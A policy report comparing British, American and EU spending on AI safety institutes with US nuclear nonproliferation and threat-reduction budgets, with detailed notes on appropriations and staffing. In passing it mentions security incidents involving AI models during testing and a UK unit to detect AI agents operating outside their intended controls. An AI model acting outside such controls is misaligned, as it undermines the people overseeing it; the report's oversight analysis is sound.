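# Government AI safety budgets compared with defense research and threat-reduction programs

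## What is being compared and how government budgets are counted

Government AI safety spending covers testing of advanced AI models and research on keeping AI systems under human control. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, when Britain, the United States and other countries began to set up AI safety institutes. Governments have spent money for decades on countering nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on guarding against technological surprise in war, and this work has its own agencies, laboratories and budget accounts. This report compares the size of the two kinds of spending and considers whether the threats differ enough to explain the gap.

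The US federal center that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that the administration requested $2.39 billion for fiscal year 2027 for nuclear nonproliferation, the work of keeping nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. That is 239 times as much, but the comparison is rough. Congress has granted the $10 million, while the $2.39 billion is only a request, for a different year and for an account that also covers nuclear counterterrorism.

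### The institutes and the older agencies

An AI safety institute is a public body, usually small, whose staff test advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and study how to make the models safer. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and weaknesses in advanced Chinese models among the subjects of the center's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026), the junior minister responsible for AISI, said it was founded to gain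 a deeper understanding of the risks of the most advanced models.

These bodies have less power than the word "safety" may suggest. ABC News contrasts the US center with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI center began with companies that had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report uses "CAISI" for every period because the FY2026 and FY2027 budget documents use that name.

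On the other side of the comparison stand three agencies and a program:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military, so that new technology surprises America's adversaries and not America.
- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.
- Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), a program that began in 1991 and that DTRA now runs, helps other countries secure or destroy such weapons and their materials.
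- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, makes America's nuclear warheads and also runs programs against the spread of nuclear weapons.

NNSA's total budget can't be used to measure threat reduction because the agency also maintains nuclear weapons. Of the $32.8 billion it requested for FY2027, $27.4 billion was for warheads and the factories and laboratories that support them. About 7% was for the nonproliferation account, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* describes as funding both nonproliferation and nuclear counterterrorism. Of the amount requested for that account, $686 million was for counterterrorism and incident response.

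In September 2025, President Trump authorized the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War, and its FY2027 budget uses that name. Both names refer to the same organization. DARPA and DTRA keep "Defense" in their titles.

### Requested, enacted, spent

US federal budgets run on a fiscal year (FY) that starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. The president normally sends Congress a request by the first Monday in February, eight months ahead, and Congress can raise, cut or drop any line of it. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), Congress then votes on budget authority rather than directly on spending. Budget authority is legal permission for an agency to sign contracts and take on other obligations. The resulting payments, called "outlays", sometimes come years later. An "enacted" figure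 is therefore the amount of budget authority in a signed law.

Congress also passes authorizing laws, which set up programs and often name a sum without providing the money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, CAISI will get none of that money until Congress appropriates it. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for FY2026. NNSA's funding follows the same two steps, with approval from the yearly defense authorization act and money from a separate energy and water appropriations act.

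Budget requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. For FY2026 the administration requested $18.8 billion for NASA, and Congress gave it $24.4 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST may see something similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists its FY2026 appropriation as $1,847 million and the FY2027 request as $854 million. As of June 2026, the House version of the FY2027 bill would give NIST $1,300 million. The FY2026 appropriation also included $663 million for local projects that members of Congress had chosen by name. Gates and Szakal show that, without those projects, NIST had $1,184 million.

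Enacted figures have weaknesses too. They often come late. Since 1977 Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills on time for only three fiscal years, 1989, 1995 and 1997. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at a specified level. President Trump signed the FY2026 act that funds both NIST and NNSA on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. Congress can also take money back, as it did in 2025 when it cancelled $9.4 billion of earlier appropriations. Some figures are minimums or maximums rather than exact amounts. The explanatory statement behind CAISI's FY2026 money sets a floor of $55 million for NIST's work on AI and, within that, a ceiling of $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million.

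The amount an agency has spent by the end of the year is called "outturn" in Britain and "actuals" or outlays in the United States. It would be the best basis for a comparison, but it is published last. The newest completed year in the president's FY2027 budget is FY2025. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026) gives outturn up to 2025/26, which ended in March 2026, and plans after that. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which includes AISI, warns that its own plans are a guide and will not necessarily match outturn, because it may move money between years and programs.

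### How £240 million can mean £60 million

In October 2025 the British government announced its research budgets up to 2029/30. The press release, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, includes £240 million for AISI, with no yearly figure. The detailed table that DSIT published the same day lists £60 million a year for four years, which is 9% less than the £66 million AISI had in 2025/26. According to a footnote to the table, the money is enough to maintain current operations.

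In 2026/27, AISI has about a quarter as much money as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's funder of high-risk research. A quick reader of the press release would also wrongly conclude that AISI is slightly the larger of the two. The release gives AISI's budget as a four-year sum, but the ARIA budget a few lines above it is annual, at £220 million a year, rising to £400 million.

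American figures should be read with the same care. The GAO (2005), Congress's audit office, distinguishes budget authority that lasts one year, several years or indefinitely, and all of it can appear under the year in which Congress grants it. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its FY2027 budget includes $46 billion for military AI infrastructure. The department describes this as a multi-year investment, but the whole sum is in its request for one year. The sum is also part of a $350 billion block that depends on Congress passing a separate bill. The overview does not state how many years the investment covers, so an annual figure cannot be calculated from it.

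### Money that appears twice

Budget documents group money by purpose, and one program can serve several purposes. The Department of War lists $20.6 billion for defense against drones and, under another heading, $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance". Because $14.4 billion of counter-drone money appears under both headings, the total is $59.8 billion. Simply adding the two figures gives $74.2 billion, which overstates the total by almost a quarter.

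Threat-reduction budgets can also be double-counted, on a smaller scale. DTRA runs CTR, so adding a separate CTR line to a DTRA total that includes the program counts CTR's money twice. On the AI side, CAISI's $10 million is part of NIST's $55 million. Repeated announcements can also lead to double counting. AISI's £240 million appeared in the June 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and again in October, as part of the £55 billion for research. Adding the two announcements together would give £480 million, twice the actual amount.

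### What counts as AI safety spending

No government keeps an account called "AI safety", so the result depends on the choice of what to count. Two definitions give the low and high ends of the range.

The narrow definition covers public spending on testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as a CAISI test of whether a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also covers alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The broad definition adds public spending on AI regulators and on defenses against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. For example, it includes the salaries of the European officials who enforce the EU's AI Act.

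Some items are hard to classify. AISI runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for research on preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Protecting critical systems sounds more like defense than the study of models, but the fund counts as narrow because AISI mainly researches advanced models. The fund is so small that the choice hardly matters.

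The choice of program to compare against matters a good deal more. NNSA's nonproliferation account funds research, teams that can leave at short notice to remove nuclear material from a foreign country, and teams that respond to nuclear incidents. Only about a third of the FY2026 money was for research and development. Comparing the whole account with an AI safety budget that covers only testing and research makes nuclear spending look too large, so the broad definition of AI safety spending is fairer here. The narrow definition is better suited to comparisons with a research agency such as DARPA.

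The broad definition needs a limit. The Department of War requested $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities in FY2027. Some of that will surely help against attackers who use AI, but counting all of it would dwarf every other item and eliminate the gap simply because of how spending was defined. This report therefore counts only defenses that a government has expressly tied to AI.

Both definitions leave out the far larger sums that governments spend on building and using AI. For example, they exclude the Department of War's $2.2 billion for research on AI techniques for military and business purposes. In Britain, AISI gets 12% of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which also includes a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research.

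### Years, currencies and orders of magnitude

All figures are annual unless otherwise noted. For American agencies, this report uses enacted FY2026 budgets, the latest year for which their documents give matching enacted figures, and shows the FY2027 requests alongside them. Britain's financial year runs from April to March, so the American FY2026 overlaps two British years. The report uses British figures for 2026/27. AISI's figure is £60 million for that year, compared with £66 million for the year before.

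This report converts pounds to dollars at £1 = $1.33. AISI's budget is therefore about $80 million, in line with the ABC News report that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. A rate 10% higher or lower would change the British figure by $8 million, which is small compared with a nonproliferation budget of more than $2 billion. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation. This makes almost no difference within a single year, but AISI's flat £60 million budget will buy less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27 if prices rise at all.

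Gaps this wide are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100, and three are a factor of 1,000. In FY2026 Congress enacted $2,367 million for NNSA's nonproliferation account and up to $10 million for CAISI, a ratio of 237, or somewhat more than two orders of magnitude. For FY2027 the administration requested $2,390 million and $28 million, a ratio of 85, or slightly less than two orders of magnitude. The nuclear figure is nearly the same in both years, so almost all of the change in the ratio comes from the requested increase for CAISI. That increase is $18 million if measured from the $10 million ceiling, or $17 million if measured from the $11 million that NIST's budget office uses.

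## Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a new team, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to many uses. The taskforce was to work on making these models safe and on strengthening Britain's own ability to build and use them. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with a narrower focus on testing advanced models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament that month, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he argued that Britain could get the economic benefits of AI only if it reduced the risks, and he named national security and crime among the government's concerns.

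The £100 million had no yearly rate, so it can't be compared directly with later budgets. At AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million, it would have lasted about eighteen months. The £66 million is budgeted rather than actual spending, because DSIT published the figure in October 2025, with five months of the financial year left.

DSIT planned to cut AISI's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year for the following four years. The four-year total of £240 million is £24 million less than AISI would have received if its budget had stayed the same. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real cut of 16%. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, which would explain how DSIT expects to maintain current operations on less, but its table gives no breakdown.

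### AISI beside the department's other research budgets

AISI's £240 million is the smallest of the nine lines in DSIT's table of research plans and 0.4% of the £55.4 billion total. Most of that total goes to UK Research and Innovation, which funds research in universities and companies, so the smaller lines make a better comparison.

| Budget line (£ million) | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change, 2025/26 to 2029/30 |
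|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 679 | 720 | +8% |
| Met Office | 310 | 327 | 347 | +12% |
| National Academies | 217 | 219 | 235 | +8% |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 145 | +12% |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9% |

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets more than five times as much as AISI in 2026/27. Its budget rises by £129 million to £456 million in 2027/28, when a payment for its new supercomputer falls due. That one-year increase is more than twice AISI's annual budget. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets more than twice as much as AISI.

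The only other budget line that is lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26 is Britain's contribution to EU research programs. DSIT attributes that fall partly to the end of a temporary guarantee scheme and partly to an automatic correction it expects in Britain's payments, neither of which has to do with priorities. ARIA's budget, part of which funds its own AI safety program, more than doubles, and DSIT says it will look to increase it further if new investment opportunities arise. By 2029/30 AISI would have 15% as much money as ARIA, down from 36% in 2025/26.

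The government set similar priorities in its £2 billion of funding for the AI action plan. Civil Service World lists up to £500 million of it for a Sovereign AI Unit, about twice AISI's share. The government set up that unit in November 2025 to support British AI companies. In October 2025, the government was planning for a small and slightly shrinking safety institute within a growing research budget.

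### The extra £120 million

The plan lasted a year before the finance minister, John Healey, announced a further £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to growing concern about AI and cyber attacks. In the preceding months, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put governments under pressure to regulate.

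The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), attaches no years to the £120 million. Any new annual figure is therefore an estimate, and it depends heavily on the period:

- Over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, the money would add £30 million a year and bring AISI to £90 million.
- Over the three years from 2027/28, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI to £100 million.
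- Over only two years, it would bring AISI to £120 million a year, after which the budget would fall back to £60 million.

The funding seems most likely to be spread over three years. The Budget came more than halfway through 2026/27, and DSIT's existing plan ends in 2029/30, which leaves three full financial years. The same package includes £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). That is weak evidence for a three-year period, since the government can spread each item differently and could revise the later years at the next spending review.

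AISI's total budget for the four years depends less on timing. It rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million, as long as AISI gets all the new money by March 2030. That averages £90 million a year, 36% more than in 2025/26, so the October 2026 money more than reverses the cut of a year earlier.

£60 million remains the firm figure for 2026/27 to compare with the American programs. Congress enacted an FY2026 budget for nuclear nonproliferation about 30 times as large, or about 18 times as large as an AISI budget of £100 million would be.

 

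### Staff, tests and access to models

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) says that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. That averages a little over one model a month since the institute began in November 2023. The staff count seems to have changed little by October 2026, when Narayan (2026) spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, though the phrase is vague enough to allow for some growth.

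Salaries probably account for less than half of the budget. If 100 technical employees each cost £150,000 a year, including pension and taxes, together they would cost £15 million, a quarter of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, research and grants to outside researchers. AISI pays less than private companies, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government.

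They also report that AISI's pre-release tests of models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and safety nonprofits in several countries use AISI's tools. It has also published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

The AI Security Institute recently compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous ability found in a closed model may therefore be available to everyone within half a year.

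Much of this work depends on access to models before release, which more money can't secure. AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its pre-release access has come under threat. DSIT reports access agreements with the major developers, but these are voluntary. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their public release.

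Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called that beginning modest and insufficient, but argued that earlier laws had failed because the state lacked the ability to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has the expertise but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to give AISI a significant role in developing technical standards. HM Treasury lists standards among the purposes of the £120 million, so not all of the new money will go to testing.

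### The October package under the broad definition

AISI was one item in a much larger package. By Budget day it came to more than £700 million, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, an article for the newspaper *City AM*. Much of that supports British AI companies and falls outside both definitions of AI safety spending. The main items divide as follows:

| Item | £ million | Where it counts |
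|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Narrow and broad |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Broad only |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Broad only |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Broad only |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Broad only |
| Cyber security for public services | 24 | Neither |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Neither |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | 60 | Neither |

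On these choices the package contains £120 million of new money under the narrow definition and £455 million under the broad one, nearly four times as much.

The National Agentic Security Unit is the hardest item to classify. It will detect when AI agents (systems that act on their own) operate outside their intended controls, and it will respond to the incidents they cause. Its subject is close to AISI's, but it will deal with systems already in use, which makes it more like a public defense than a testing program. Counting it in the narrow total would raise that total to £160 million and leave the broad total unchanged.

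The £165 million for biosecurity is harder to classify because both parts of it would help in a natural epidemic as well as in an attack planned with a chatbot. Of this money, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. The government has presented the whole initiative as part of its answer to AI risks, so it meets the broad definition. A stricter count that left out the £65 million would reduce the broad total to £390 million.

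OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not public spending, so they don't belong in either total, but they could be worth twice the government's contribution to the laboratory. Both companies are among those whose models AISI tests.

The £130 million for cyber defense funds the Shield and the Vulnerability Centre. The Shield will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure. £25 million of its budget is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies, so part of it is also industrial policy. The Centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. According to Stan, Narayan said such tools had already found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The argument for counting this money as defense against AI-enabled attacks is that attackers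 can run similar tools.

The £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities is not explicitly linked to AI. The £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 is not either, as DSIT describes it as a response to attacks by states and criminals in general. Counting that plan would raise the broad total by almost half.

If the government spreads all the new money evenly over three years, Britain will spend about £212 million ($282 million) a year under the broad definition, including AISI's existing £60 million, and £100 million under the narrow one. Actual spending will vary more from year to year, since a new laboratory usually costs most while it is being built and equipped.

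## The US center for testing AI models

The American counterpart of AISI dates from November 2023, the same month as the British institute, and is on its third name. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and it became CAISI. It is now CAISSI, and the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence according to ABC News. The House bill to put the center into law would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, again abbreviated CAISI, Roll Call reports.

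The center's budget has changed little, though its name has changed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for FY2024, its first appropriation. For FY2025 Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which normally carries the previous year's level forward, and for FY2026 it set the same ceiling as in FY2024.

| Fiscal year | All AI work at NIST ($ million) | CAISI ($ million) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
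| 2024 | – | up to 10 | Enacted |
| 2025 | 51 | about 10, if carried forward | Full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | 56 | up to 10 (11 in NIST's accounts) | Enacted |
| 2027 | 73 | 27 or 28 | Requested |
| 2027 | – | up to 15 | House committee |

### The $55 million and the $10 million

CAISI's share of NIST's AI funding for FY2026 is at most $10 million. Some reports give the center's budget as $55 million, which is the minimum for all of NIST's AI work. This error makes CAISI's budget appear to be about 70% of AISI's, when it is about an eighth.

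The center's supporters understood the distinction. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organizations, including universities, think tanks and software companies, wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations panels. In their letter, they give both figures correctly and ask Congress to increase them, without naming a sum.

Most of the other $45 million pays for guidelines, benchmarks and standards for AI systems in general. NIST also publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Some of this work makes AI safer, but it has little to do with testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, so it falls outside the narrow definition. Including all of it would raise the US total from $10 million to $55 million, and the FY2026 nuclear nonproliferation account would then be 43 times as large instead of 237 times.

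NIST's own accounts show $56 million for AI in FY2026 and a "base" of $11 million for CAISI, each $1 million more than the amount in the law. The $56 million is consistent with the law, which sets a minimum of $55 million. The $11 million is harder to reconcile with the law's $10 million ceiling, and the ceiling is the safer figure for what Congress enacted.

In FY2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million to salaries, contracts and other obligations, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It planned to commit $70 million in FY2026, more than that year's appropriation, by using the leftover money. These figures cover the whole AI program, so CAISI may have spent its share faster or slower. They suggest that a shortage of appropriated money was not the only thing holding back the work in 2025.

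### The request for FY2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to more than double the center's budget. Gates and Szakal put the proposed increase at $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's formal submission lists an increase of $16 million, to a total of $27 million.

*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, probably explains the difference. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would cover rising costs. NIST applied the cost adjustment to all of its AI work at about the same rate as to its other research, so only a small part of that adjustment belongs to the center. $27 million is therefore the better figure. Using it hardly changes the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, since the ratio between the two FY2027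 requests rises only from 85 to 89.

NIST justifies the increase largely by saying it will speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate its foreign competitors. The planned work sounds more like that of a safety institute. About $11 million of the new money would go to rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

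This second part may not all be safety spending. A test for political slant doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, though the same $5 million could also pay for evaluations of dangerous abilities. Leaving out the whole $5 million would reduce the request to about $22 million under the narrow definition.

The administration proposed CAISI's increase alongside a 14% cut to NIST's laboratory budget, from $844 million to $729 million. AI was the only research area whose budget would rise. Quantum science would fall from $90 million to $62 million. Biotechnology would fall from $57 million to $38 million, a cut larger than CAISI's gain. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $3 million.

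Some of those cuts could affect the center indirectly. CAISI's subjects include cyber attacks and biological threats, and NIST's other laboratories employ experts on both. It is hard to tell from a budget document how much the center relies on them, but $16 million of new money for CAISI might not add $16 million worth of expertise on the dangers of AI across NIST.

### What Congress has done with it

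In the draft report printed before its vote, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provides up to $15 million for CAISI, a little over half of what the administration wanted. That would raise the ceiling by half, but NIST would also have to run a grant program for making AI chips more secure and verifying their location, and then write voluntary standards based on the results. The draft sets no amount for the grants, so it is unclear how much of the extra $5 million would be left for testing models. Verifying chips' locations is mainly a way to enforce export controls, and money spent on it would not count as AI safety spending under the narrow definition.

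The committee advanced the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. It would also keep quantum science funding at or above its FY2026 level, leaving about $32 million less than requested for all other laboratory work.

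The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money should support. It has no figure for CAISI, whose share would appear in the longer explanatory statement.

Neither bill is law. A stopgap funds the government until 11 December 2026, and negotiations on the full-year bills were still under way on 19 November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

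Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's rate of funding, which would hold CAISI at up to $10 million a year. Congress can write in exceptions, and the Senate's version of the stopgap included some of the president's requests, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The increase for CAISI was probably not one of them, because ABC News still gave the center's budget as $10 million a year in November. At that rate, the center has about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December.

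The separate bill to put the center into law would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" when the House science committee took up the bill in June. He proposed $100 million a year instead, arguing that the center would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount.

Obernolte then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million but didn't want an argument about the number to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire.

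The $100 million was the largest figure that any committee member proposed for the center. It is more than AISI's current budget, but the FY2026 nonproliferation account is about 24 times as large. The $100 million would have been only an authorization, and House appropriators had settled on $15 million a month earlier.

### Tasks, staff and published tests

The center is supposed to do a lot for an organization of its size. NIST wants it to lead collaborative research on commercial AI systems and track AI progress in the United States and elsewhere, in addition to testing for security threats. The administration's AI Action Plan also gives it a part in a DARPA-led research program.

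Congress keeps proposing new tasks for NIST, which does much of its AI work through CAISI. House appropriators want NIST to produce a voluntary framework for the security of AI systems within 180 days of the bill's enactment. It would cover supply chains, model validation, access controls and continuous monitoring. The appropriators set the same deadline for guidance on the security risks of open-source models. They also want help for small businesses and encourage NIST to work on standards for AI agents. Several of the bills that the science committee approved in June would give NIST more AI work, including a program to track flaws in AI systems and research on how to determine the origin of digital content. CAISI would not do all of this work, but NIST would still need to find staff for it.

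NIST's submission has no separate staff count for the center. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in FY2026, fewer than AISI's technical staff alone. If CAISI's share of the posts matched its share of the money, it would have about 18. This is a rough estimate, since a testing center may spend more on computing and less on salaries than a standards group.

The FY2027 request would add 34 posts, and their job titles are a good guide to what the center lacks. The posts include five AI research scientists, five scientists to design and run evaluations, and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries are about $144,000 for most of the technical posts and $169,000 for the senior ones, well below what leading AI companies pay for similar skills. NIST assumes that the new posts will be empty for a quarter of the year while it recruits, so pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less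 than a third of the requested increase. The rest is for research contracts, equipment, outside services and other costs.

NIST has also set targets for the number of test reports the center publishes:

| Published reports on frontier models | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The extra $16 million would produce four more published reports in 2027, at $4 million each. That figure overstates the cost of a report, because the center also does unpublished work for the government and would spend much of the first year's money on recruitment and equipment. Even so, a dozen reports a year is a modest goal when several companies release new frontier models many times a year. Without the increase, the center would publish about one report a quarter.

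### No permanent head and no published reports

By the time Congress was considering those targets, the center had stopped publishing. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it was no longer releasing reports on the safety of AI systems. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had still not resumed publishing.

The article also describes unstable leadership at the center. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, an agency with about 2,500 staff, has also served as the center's acting director. Other employees have left as well.

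Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

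Critics worry that the arrangement could politicize judgments about cyber attacks and biological weapons. They also fear that officials could alter or tone down the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could act in the public interest.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the center has stopped publishing reports, so outsiders cannot check, which makes the worry more reasonable. The center also has no legal independence, because Congress has not yet passed the law that would establish the center.

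Other people argue that being close to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence seems plausible. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they do. A center with the president's attention would be an obvious candidate for that job.

The argument about money is weaker. In April, well before the reported change, the administration asked for more than twice the center's budget, and House appropriators cut the proposed increase. Support from outside the government has not made up the difference, although OpenAI, whose models such a center would test, has urged policymakers to give the center more funding.

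The White House could press Congress harder, and it might well succeed because the request is so small. It can't easily provide the money itself. According to Federal Budget IQ, the FY2026 agreement requires agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before shifting funds away from the programs listed in it.

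## The European AI Office and the other national institutes

The European Union's nearest equivalent to AISI and CAISI is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its main job is to enforce the EU's 2024 AI Act, and fewer than a third of its employees work in its AI safety unit. Canada, Singapore, Japan and several other countries have bodies closer to the British model, but most are small and some have never announced a budget.

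### The AI Office's budget

The usual figure for the AI Office is €46.5 million. It comes from *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The brief describes the sum as set-up money taken from existing budgets and does not say what period it covers. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) takes its budget totals from the same think tank and assumes that the EU's total covers five years. That would give the office €9.3 million a year, or about $11 million at €1 = $1.18.

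The EU did not add money to its budget for the office. Kroet (2024) reports in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that the Commission planned to fund the office by rearranging the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for cybersecurity and supercomputing projects. When countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked where the money would come from, the Commission replied that it had not counted on any additional financing in the EU's 2021–2027 long-term budget.

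The 2024 plan for the European AI Office called for about 100 staff. By June 2026 the office had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If a cost per employee is available, staff numbers give a better estimate of the office's current cost than its set-up funding does.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed putting the AI Office in charge of many more AI systems. The proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimates that the new work would need 53 full-time staff and €7.7 million in 2027. That comes to about €146,000 per person, including some spending on things other than pay. At that rate, 140 employees would cost about €20 million ($24 million) a year, more than twice the €9.3 million.

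Even €20 million may be too low. Of the 53 staff, 48 would be contract employees or experts on loan from national governments, each paid about €101,000. The other five would be permanent officials, each paid €188,000. An office with a larger share of officials would cost more per head.

### A regulator with a testing unit

Most of that money has little to do with testing models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Four of them mainly promote AI or apply it to fields such as robotics and health, so their budgets fall outside both definitions of AI safety spending. Of the other two, the AI Safety unit fits the narrow definition, and the Regulation and Compliance unit fits only the broad one.

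These two units had 71 employees in total in summer 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reported 36 in the evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On either count, the unit's staff is well under half the size of AISI's technical staff.

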